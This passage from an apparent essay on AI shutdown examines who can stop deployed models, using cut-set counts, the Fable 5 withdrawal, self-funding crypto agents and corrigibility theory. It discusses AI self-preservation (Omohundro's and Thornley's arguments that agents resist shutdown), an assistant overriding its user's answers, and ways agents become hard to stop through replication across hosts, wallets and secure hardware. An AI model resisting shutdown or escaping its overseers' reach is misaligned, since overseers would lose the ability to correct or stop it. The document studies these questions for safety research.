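Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him without the help of another. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that he is no freer if all three are kind, because only their kindness protects him. Simpson's other example is a Dalit, a man from the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. Even if every villager has sincerely given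 up caste prejudice, they could change their minds and attack him together. Anyone who lives among other people could be attacked in this way, including kings, presidents and generals, so on Pettit's account nobody is free.

One way to resist this is to count only power that a single party holds. Simpson discusses a test by the philosopher Niko Kolodny. A party passes if the interference would happen once it decided to interfere, with everyone else's will held fixed as far as possible. The developer passes because she can stop her agent whatever anyone else wants, but a lone villager who could not overpower the man at the well fails.

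The test needs care when a system shuts down only if two people agree. If both are unwilling, neither could stop the system alone, but it would be strange to call it independent for that reason. We can treat a company with a shutdown procedure as a single party, as Pettit does with a state, but not a crowd of strangers who might band together.

The distinction also matters for Tornado Cash, whose pools exist only because thousands of people run the software of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, most of them adopted a new version that moved money a hacker had taken from an investment fund, so in principle they could agree to disable the pools too. The pools are beyond everyone's power only if we count power that somebody already holds and exclude agreements that strangers might reach. Even by that standard, humans are not independent, because one person with a gun can kill almost anyone.

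For Pettit, domination depends on whether the people subject to a power can check it. The developer is entitled to stop her agent, while nobody is entitled to murder her, but that difference doesn't settle who is dominated. A kidnapper has no right to hold his victim, who is still entirely in his power. A court may have every right to imprison a citizen, and Pettit still counts citizens as free if they share control of the state equally. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When Bob refuses to hand it over at once, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. The overnight agent set no terms for the developer and has nobody to appeal to.

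It also matters how easy it is to interfere. The developer can stop the coding agent by typing a command, whereas a murderer risks prison, and the police need grounds for an arrest and must soon justify it to a court. Pettit asks for adequate security, not complete security. On his view, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear anyone's power to interfere. Most people in a reasonably lawful country are free in this sense, even though any of them could be murdered.

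This makes independence a matter of degree. Awkwardly, the hospital's scheduling agent counts as somewhat more independent than the overnight coding agent because stopping it would be far more disruptive, even though it is no better at choosing its actions.

Scale is less helpful. Nobody can switch off humanity, whereas a company that alone holds a model's weights can stop every instance of it at once. This real difference makes such a model more dependent than we are, but it concerns the whole class rather than each member. A prisoner is no less confined because other people are free, and stopping one instance of a model is just as effective for that instance if a thousand others are running.

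The defence can therefore keep its distinction between people and current AI systems, but the distinction has to rest on more than our ability to turn the systems off. People can stop most AI systems easily and without having to answer to the system for it, and nobody may treat a free adult that way. The off switch is only part of this difference, because AI agents would gain some independence if a legislature gave them a right to appeal against shutdown, even with every switch still working.

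### Bryson's case for owned machines

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, argues that machines ought to be dependent on us. By "slaves" she means servants we own, not people we own. Her definition of a robot is wider than ISO's and includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. She calls such an assistant an agent and still says that people fully own it, so she doesn't think that agency and ownership exclude each other.

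Her case rests on responsibility. People design robots and determine their goals, directly or by deciding how the robots will learn, so people should answer for what the robots do. She warns that institutions will use machines to escape this responsibility. If a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, for example, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. She also worries that people will give robots time and affection they would otherwise give one another, partly because it is so convenient to have a companion they can turn off when they want to go to bed.

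Bryson concludes that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners have no obligations. A robot's body should be easy to replace, and its memories should be continuously backed up elsewhere, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person. But this advice makes robots harder to turn off permanently, because anyone who wants to stop one for good must also reach the backup, from which it could resume in a new body.

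Bryson's argument and Pettit's are compatible, though they use slavery in opposite ways. Pettit objects to slavery because the slave is a person, and Bryson accepts owning robots because she thinks they are not persons and that we should avoid building any that are. We can't tell which machines are persons by checking for an off switch, since a Roman master could have his slave killed and the slave was still a person.

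Bryson's claim that people determine a robot's goals is more doubtful. Developers now train models rather than writing goals into them, and sometimes get behaviour they did not intend and cannot fully explain. They still caused that behaviour, so her conclusion about responsibility can stand, but developers can cause a machine to have goals without choosing them.

Bryson's view is better than the switch criterion on responsibility. Suppose a company loses control of its AI system and nobody can stop it. Under the criterion, the system is now an independent agent rather than the company's product, and the company could try to use that as an excuse. For Bryson, the company must answer for the system because it built it, and must also answer for losing control of it.

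### The version that survives

The switch criterion holds as a claim about power. A system depends on whoever can stop it, and that dependence is greater the more easily they can stop it and the less anyone can restrain them. An agent is independent if nobody has that power over it. Lines 1 to 3 of the classification argument hold, though independence comes in degrees. Line 4 fails, and so does the converse, because we have to establish separately that a system is an agent.

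None of this affects the safety argument. Lines 2, 3 and 4 of that argument have already failed in some cases, but in nearly all of them the system did nothing to prevent the stop. Line 3 still needs to be tested in cases where no single party has the means to stop the system or where the system works against the people trying to stop it, and line 4 in cases where the system may already be running somewhere else.

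## How deployment decides who can stop a system

The two racks of computers in the previous section differed only in where their plugs were. Real deployments of a single model can differ much more. In some, one company can end the activity with a command, while in others nobody can end it without help from several strangers.

The deployment objection rests on the fact that control of the chips, the harness, the accounts and the power supply depends on what people have bought, rented, published and agreed to. People can change all of that without altering the model's weights, so the same model can be easy to stop in one deployment and practically impossible to stop in another. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether people can turn off a particular deployment of a model, but not whether they can turn off the model itself.

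As with the racks, under the switch criterion the same model would be a tool or an independent agent depending on who rented the servers. The safety argument also becomes harder to apply, because a company can test a model for months and still not know whether people could stop it. That depends on arrangements its customers will make later.

Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, similarly says in NDTV's report that no single person controls AI as a whole, but that people can shut down a specific system if they control the machines and services it depends on. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a survey of groups of AI agents, describes a paper's similar claim that autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on what the model can do.

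### One model in four deployments

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because people can use it in several ways. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot offers it on a website, in an app and through a paid API for other companies' software. Moonshot has also published the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers.

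In the chat service, a person types questions into Moonshot's website. Moonshot runs the website, the user accounts and, we assume, the computers that hold the model, so it can close one account, take down the website or shut off the model. The user can end only her own conversation.

To run the customer's agent, the software company from the overnight example connects its harness to Moonshot's model. The company controls the harness, a cloud provider owns the rented server the harness runs on, and Moonshot controls the model service. Any of the three can stop the agent without the others' help. The business that stores the company's code could also block the agent's login, but that would only cut off its access to the code.

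With a private machine, the company downloads the weights and runs both the model and the harness on a server in its own office. It can stop both by unplugging the server, which is at least as easy as before. Moonshot and the cloud provider can no longer stop the agent, and anyone else would find it much harder. The police, for example, would have to find the server and get into the building.

Suppose somebody gives the self-funding agent a cryptocurrency wallet and installs a copy of its harness on each of four servers, rented from four companies in different countries. The copies share a record of their work, and any of them can carry on if the others stop. They buy access to the agent's model, K3.1 Pro, from any company that will sell it. Sellers would not be hard to find. When Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, seven providers were already selling access to it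 through one marketplace (Willison, 2026). Suppose seven companies also sell K3.1 Pro, and the person who set up the agent destroys his own copies of its keys. Each host can turn off its own server, and each seller can refuse the agent's payments, but none of these eleven companies can stop the agent alone.

### Counting the parts and the owners

Reliability engineers work out what keeps a system going by finding its cut sets, which are sets of parts whose removal stops the activity. A cut set is minimal if leaving any one of its parts in place would let the activity continue.

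Suppose a harness runs on one host, H, and can call any of three model providers, A, B and C. It works as long as this condition is true:

H and (A or B or C)

Cutting off provider A doesn't stop the agent, because the harness calls B instead. Cutting off all three providers does stop it, and so does cutting off its only host, H. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, B, C} and {H}. Removing H and A together would also stop the agent, but that set isn't minimal because removing H is enough.

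Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, describes how such a harness could survive the loss of a model. He compares the harness to a stage and the models to actors with understudies. If his connection to OpenAI failed, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model from Amazon, Google or xAI, and finally to a Chinese one. He concludes that people have to shut down the harness. But a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code spread across many computers, so he thinks the only guaranteed method is shutting down the whole internet.

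Nguyen is right that removing one model may achieve nothing. But his conclusion about the internet is too strong for most agents, because it applies only if nobody knows where the harness is or how many copies exist. The overnight agent's harness is on one rented server, which the cloud provider can turn off. The replacement model may also be worse at the job. An agent that needs the strongest available model to break into a bank might fail with the second strongest, so cutting off one provider could prevent the harm even though the agent keeps running.

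The table counts the parts and owners in each deployment. It leaves out electricity and internet companies, which could cut off almost any computer but rarely know what it is running.

| Deployment | What would stop it | Fewest parts | Fewest owners who must act | Owners who could do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | The website or the model service | 1 | 1 | 1: Moonshot |
| Customer's agent | The harness, the server or the model service | 1 | 1 | 3: the company, the cloud provider and Moonshot |
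| Customer's agent with three model providers | The harness, the server or all three model services | 1 | 1 | 2: the company and the cloud provider |
| Private machine | The harness, the model program or the server | 1 | 1 | 1: the company |
| Self-funding agent | All four hosts or all seven sellers | 4 | 4 | None |

The same person or company can control several parts of a system. If the harness gets all three models through one marketplace account, whoever runs the marketplace can cut off all three at once. If one company owns two of the self-funding agent's four hosts, people still have to turn off four servers but need the help of only three owners.

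The last column matters most for the classification argument because it shows that only the self-funding agent is independent. That agent runs on the same weights as the chat service, but somebody made it independent by renting servers and discarding some keys.

The safety argument is stronger when an agent has many small cut sets and weaker when it has only large ones. Suppose each owner has a 90% chance of cutting off its part in time when asked, whatever the others do. Any one of the three owners in the customer's agent can stop it, so asking all three works 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.1³). Stopping the self-funding agent requires all four hosts to act, so asking them works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice, the owners' decisions would not be independent, because a court order or an alarming news story might move several companies at once. But the difference is a good reason for Perez's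 proposal that a working stop should exist at every site where somebody could halt an agent.

The count measures what keeps an agent running but doesn't show how far its actions reach. The computer scientist Hussein Abbass considers both. According to NDTV, he divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. The chat service belongs to the first, which is centralised. An agent with one host could still belong to either of the two "decentralised" levels if it had permission to act on other machines. If it had started programs on two hundred customers' computers, turning off its host would leave those programs running.

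An owner who can stop a system on their own also has to know when to stop it. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 of the 40 every time.

### Stop controls in thirty commercial agents

Most agents that people can buy resemble the customer's agent in the table. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They used public documents and a few replies from developers, and did not test whether the controls worked.

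Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have none, although they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all her agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one of her agents were paying the wrong refunds while another answered urgent messages, she could not stop the refunds without also stopping the replies.

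An agent without a documented stop may still be easy to stop. Alibaba and n8n both publish the code of their harnesses, so a customer who runs one on her own computer can end it like any other program. HubSpot runs its Breeze platform as an online service, so customers depend on the controls HubSpot provides. They configure the agent and decide what triggers it, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform's operator nor the customer can fully see or control what the other contributes.

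With two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from the company Browser Use, a user who has sent a request can't easily intervene until the agent finishes. Someone who sees Comet filling in the wrong form might have to close the program or disconnect the computer, though neither is designed as a way to stop an agent.

Nine of the 30 agents let the user choose between model providers. If one model becomes unavailable, the user may be able to get the agent running again soon by switching to another, even if the harness doesn't switch automatically. Almost all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so three companies acting together could stop most of them. Staufer and colleagues regard this concentration as a weakness, because an outage or price change at one company could disrupt many products, but it would be useful if many agents had to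 be stopped in an emergency.

Customers can add their own ways to stop an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should shut off AI built into software the customer has bought. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents and give each one a separate identity, so that they can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests credentials that expire. If a developer went home at six in the evening and nobody renewed an agent's four-hour login, the agent would lose its access by ten, but this would also interrupt legitimate overnight work.

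### How the US government had two models withdrawn

In June 2026, the US government tested how quickly a company can stop a model whose weights it has kept private. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software, and Amazon told the government on Thursday night.

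Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal order followed at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five after the order.

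The order covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with the decision but was complying.

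Systems-safety engineers would see this as a problem with how the parts fitted together. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to AI. STAMP treats machines, people and institutions as one control structure. A controller decides what to do based on its own picture of the process it controls, sends commands through an actuator, and learns about the process from sensors. Safety depends on the whole structure, and a dangerous situation can arise even if every part behaves as designed.

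In June, the government was the controller, Amazon's report was the sensor and Anthropic's system for granting access was the actuator. All three worked, but the order restricted users by nationality and the access system couldn't tell nationalities apart, so a restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them. It would be worse if a government ordered a full shutdown and the actuator could cut off only some users, because the danger would continue even though everyone had followed instructions.

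The government may also have misjudged the danger. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. If they are right, the stop worked perfectly but did little to reduce the danger, because an attacker could have used a different model. Line 4 of the safety argument, that turning the system off will end the danger, can therefore fail even when the whole system has stopped.

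According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable was back worldwide on July 1. Anthropic could restore the models quickly because it had cut off access to the weights without destroying them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) calls the episode a 20-day showdown.

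The withdrawal is good evidence that a government can force a developer to stop a widely used model within hours if the developer holds the only copy. This evidence doesn't apply to models whose developers have given copies away.

### Why nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the website Hugging Face on November 4, 2026. A government with power over Moonshot could order it to close its chat service, and Hugging Face could delete the weights. Neither step would affect a copy that somebody had already downloaded.

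Suppose 500 organisations run the model on their own machines. Each can easily stop its own copy, because it runs on a private machine (see the earlier table). But to stop all use of the model, somebody would have to find all 500 organisations and persuade or compel each one to stop. The licence also lets people modify and redistribute the model, so more organisations might start running it in the meantime.

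Moonshot keeps some legal influence over large resellers. According to Metro Libre, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, which Moonshot could presumably refuse to sign. A refusal would matter to a large cloud provider, but not to a small company in another country or to a criminal.

Moonshot therefore had to take precautions before the release. It removed cybersecurity material from the training data, and the published model solved 81% of the problems on a demanding hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Others can retrain open weights, so this reduction may not last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing such models after malicious retraining to judge the worst case.

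Kimi K3.1 Pro's size limits who can run it. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Moonshot AI's page for the equally large K3, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell data-centre server as compatible hardware. Many people who want to run K3.1 Pro will have to rent a machine like that, and the company that rents it out can switch it off.

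Model size is a partial exception to the deployment objection, because it is a property of the model that affects which deployments are possible. A model that fits on a laptop can run in millions of places where only the laptop's owner could stop it, while K3.1 Pro can run in far fewer. So a model's design affects how easily people can stop it, although the deployment still determines who can do so in any particular case.

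Open weights also limit how long a power like the one the government used in June remains useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* estimates that advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best private ones by only several months. If that continues, a government that can order one company to withdraw a dangerous new capability may have only several months before open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, have similar capabilities. Precautions like Moonshot's could lengthen that period for hacking capabilities, as long as other developers take them too.

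### Who could stop the agents that pay their own way

Several groups have built agents that hold their own money, and some descriptions make them sound unstoppable. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, cites the project Spore.fun and says that such agents pay for their own computing "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, developed Spore.fun, an experiment in evolution among AI agents (*A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, 2025). Each agent has a cryptocurrency token that people can buy. When the total value of the tokens reaches a threshold, given as 500,000, the agent can produce two "child" agents. The parent's token holders vote on what the children will be like, so people still have a say in which agents come to exist.

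The claim that nobody can stop these agents relies largely on secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program's data encrypted while the program runs. An agent can create its passwords and keys there, and even the computer's owner can't read them. This prevents other people from taking over the agent's wallet or impersonating it, but the owner can still stop the agent by turning the computer off.

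*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that created the credentials for its wallet and its account on the social network X inside secure hardware, which would release them only after a set time. Until then, no developer could act as the agent, but X could still have suspended the account, and whoever ran the computer could have shut it down.

The Automaton, an AI agent released by Conway Research in February 2026, has to earn enough money to keep running. Conway Research describes four levels of activity, depending on how much money the agent has left. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and when they reach zero it stops. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, explains that the agent can buy computing from a service called Conway Cloud without a person approving each purchase. According to a summary published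 by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Conway's own closed servers handle the accounting and payments, and Conway Cloud supplies the virtual machines. If so, Conway could stop every Automaton that uses its service. However, Conway publishes the agent's code, so somebody could adapt it to run elsewhere.

Another self-funding agent, paid-apijj, was worse off. It had less than a day's funding left after six cycles of work when its host, the platform build or die, published its status in *paid-apijj*. The platform could have stopped it, and so could Anthropic, because the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It would soon have stopped anyway unless it earned money or somebody topped up its deposit.

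*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a wallet alone doesn't make an agent independent of human control, and these cases support that conclusion. A wallet lets an agent make payments without a person's approval, but operators can still shut down the model or the servers. Tornado Cash was different because its pools ran entirely on the blockchain. A large model is far too big to run there, so an agent that keeps its money on a blockchain still needs hardware that someone owns to run its model.

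Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to become harder to stop. They describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, while a sponsor pays for everything | End the program or withdraw its credentials |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its costs | Shut down its host, however much money it has |
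| 3 | Sets up new copies of itself on other hosts | Remove copies faster than it starts new ones |
| 4 | Also changes its own methods and code as conditions change | As at level 3, against an agent that adapts |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, which include model replies, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 left for its other costs. The figures come from different systems, so they show only that breaking even is plausible.

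In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no agent had reached level 4, and that one of the main obstacles was unreliable performance on long jobs. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so that obstacle is probably smaller. Developers may still be reluctant to give up control, because most want to collect the profits. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer, who could then withdraw the money to stop the copies from operating or multiplying.

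Cutting off an agent's income is a slow way to stop it. If the self-funding agent with four hosts had $1,000 and each copy cost $168 a week, it could run for about ten days after its income stopped. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that such an agent only goes bankrupt, and that anyone with spare money could restart it. That assumes a host still has the agent's files and is willing to run them.

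Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer without ruling them out. They are probably right, because an agent needs only a few willing hosts. But in every documented example here, at least one company, and often several, could have stopped the system. The self-funding agent in the table is still hypothetical, though somebody could build one from services already on sale.

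### A count that can go out of date

Who can stop a model depends on how it is deployed, so an off switch doesn't tell us what kind of thing the model is. This is a weaker objection to the safety argument, because we can apply that argument to each deployment separately by asking who could stop it, through which parts and how quickly. Asking this is also useful for companies, which can often make an agent easier to stop by changing a contract or a login.

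However, the objection assumes that the system doesn't change its own deployment. Every count in this section describes the parts at one moment, and people chose all of those parts. Suppose the overnight coding agent has permission to rent servers. It copies its harness to a second server to run tests faster, and both copies keep working. The developer doesn't know about the second server, so she still believes that she can stop the agent by shutting down the first. She would now have to shut down both.

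By morning, who can stop the agent depends partly on what it did overnight, as well as on what the developer decided at six o'clock. The agent stayed within its permissions, and this could happen without it trying to avoid a shutdown.

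## Whether an agent will let itself be switched off

The overnight coding agent copied its harness to a second server only to run tests faster, but this made it harder to stop. Another agent might make itself harder to stop on purpose. Line 3 of the safety argument, that people will turn the system off in time once they learn of the danger, would then depend on the agent's choices as well as people's.

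Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so what it wants, if it wants anything, doesn't affect whether it gets shut down. But if an agent knows about its off switch and can disable it, whether it shuts down depends partly on what it wants. "Wants" here need only mean that the agent acts as if it had a goal.

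### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that ordinary goals are enough to make a machine resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), he reasoned that rational agents will pursue self-preservation because it makes them more likely to achieve their goals later.

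Suppose the overnight agent's only goal is to repair the invoicing program. If a colleague stops it at two in the morning, the program stays broken, so the agent has a reason to prevent the stop. Once it has finished the repair at four, it has no reason to stay on, because switching it off no longer interferes with its goal.

A system that only answers questions may have no reason to resist being switched off. If someone asks a chat model for the capital of Peru, the job is finished once the model replies, and switching it off afterwards doesn't undo that. But this depends on the system's goal rather than the question-and-answer format. If developers trained a system to give as many correct answers as possible over a calendar year, it could have a reason to resist, because a shutdown at the end of March would prevent nine months of answers.

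Some simple programs already avoid being stopped, though nobody designed them to. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments with curiosity-driven programs that play video games. The programs avoided dying even when death only returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many arguments for existential risk, thinks Omohundro's argument needs more premises. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on can help with one while harming another. If the coding agent also cares about doing what its developer wants, her order to stop is a reason to stop, even with the repair half done. He adds that an agent with goals that involve people has little reason to stay on if doing so would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe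 would ruin most of those goals.

The argument shows that an agent has a reason to resist being switched off if it has an unfinished goal, knows that someone may stop it, has a way to prevent it, and cares about nothing that outweighs the goal. Thorstad is right that this doesn't show that agents in general will resist. Designers can try to remove any of the four conditions.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the property that designers are after. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite its default reasons to resist. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible system:

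- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

An obvious approach is to adjust the agent's goal so that it is equally satisfied whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, but then it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the work in *New paper* (2014), which acknowledges that no proposal had yet met all the requirements and calls the problem "wide-open".

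Corrigibility also has to cover whatever an agent sets in motion. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down too. If the coding agent stopped when told to but three helpers it had started kept running, it would not count as shut down.

### Why an uncertain machine might defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their machine tries to do what is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the machine off.

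Suppose the coding agent is considering a rewrite of the part of the program that calculates tax, and the developer is at her desk. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the rewrite is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If she never makes a mistake, she will allow a good rewrite and stop a bad one.

| What the agent does | If the rewrite is good (probability 0.6) | If the rewrite is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
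|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a faultless developer | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the developer's decision is evidence of whether the rewrite is good. If she stops the agent, the rewrite must have been bad, so the agent is better off stopped by its own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

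Real people make mistakes. If the developer judges wrongly at a rate e, whether the rewrite is good or bad, the expected value of deferring is:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting. At 40%, both are worth 2. At 50%, her decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1.

The same calculation works for any probability p that the rewrite is good. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring beats acting only if e is less than 1 − p. The agent should therefore defer to the developer only if she is wrong less often than it would be by going ahead.

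A machine that is certain the rewrite is worth +10 therefore gains nothing by deferring. If the developer never makes mistakes, acting and deferring are both worth +10, and if there is any chance she will make one, deferring is worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as a reason to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

They also accept that some people shouldn't have the switch. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, giving the child an off button would be irresponsible, because the car is confident about what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it.

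### Neth's assistant that stops asking

The toddler is an easy case because we agree that the car should ignore the child. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that the same reasoning can lead a machine to ignore a competent adult.

In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average, slightly more than booking without asking.

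If Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is fooling herself about what she would enjoy, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if e is above about 1.2%. The threshold is this low because Rob expects Alice to lose very little from a bad booking and a lot from missing a good one.

Rob might also ask Alice and then ignore her answer. If Rob is free to choose after hearing Alice, its best policy at an error rate of 2% is to book whatever she says. An agent can therefore value information about what we want without letting us decide.

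Neth also questions whether an agent would always value the information. Mathematicians have proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. An agent that suspects it will misinterpret the answer may also have good reason not to ask. A realistic agent should suspect this, because revising beliefs exactly takes too much computing in complicated cases.

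If a machine's starting beliefs are sensible, it is reasonable for it not to defer to someone who is likely to be wrong. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making machines uncertain about what people want because programmers can't reliably write it down, and Neth argues that giving a machine the right starting beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard. A machine that is badly mistaken but very confident will treat its owner's order to stop as a mistake, so its incentive to defer is weakest when switching it off matters most.

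*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which mistakes in a machine's programmed objective remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Giving the person or the machine more information doesn't reliably help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that it can make the machine defer to the person more or less.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks more generally what we can infer about how an agent will treat a shutdown button if we know only that its preferences are orderly and that it is useful.

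Thornley's First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions affect only the chance that someone presses it. Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are consistent and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes. He also assumes that it doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself. Such an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers to stay on, and will try to cause it if it prefers to be off.

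This would matter little if useful agents didn't care whether they were on or off. The Second Theorem shows that they usually will care, if they can compare every pair of outcomes. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short or a long run and find from 0 to 5 facts, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run and a long run that each find 3 facts. It must then prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3, and a short run with 4 to the long run with 3. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

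The Third Theorem is about patience, a willingness to accept less now for more later, which also makes an agent useful on a long job. Thornley shows that even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. If the fact-finder could spend an hour disabling its button, losing 3 facts, and so gain five more hours at 3 facts an hour, a perfectly patient version would give up the 3 facts to gain 15.

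To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' assumptions. An agent that can't think one step ahead would violate one, but it would be useless.

Thorstad thinks the best assumption to reject is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with its shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An AI agent could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked. Either of two reasons would be enough for this: it might take the request as a warning that something is going wrong, or it might care about obeying.

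Thornley answers that developers could try to train in this aversion, but they can't yet predict or explain their systems' behaviour well enough to be confident that it would be strong and general. So the two philosophers largely agree about what a safe agent would be like, but disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one, which is a question for experiments.

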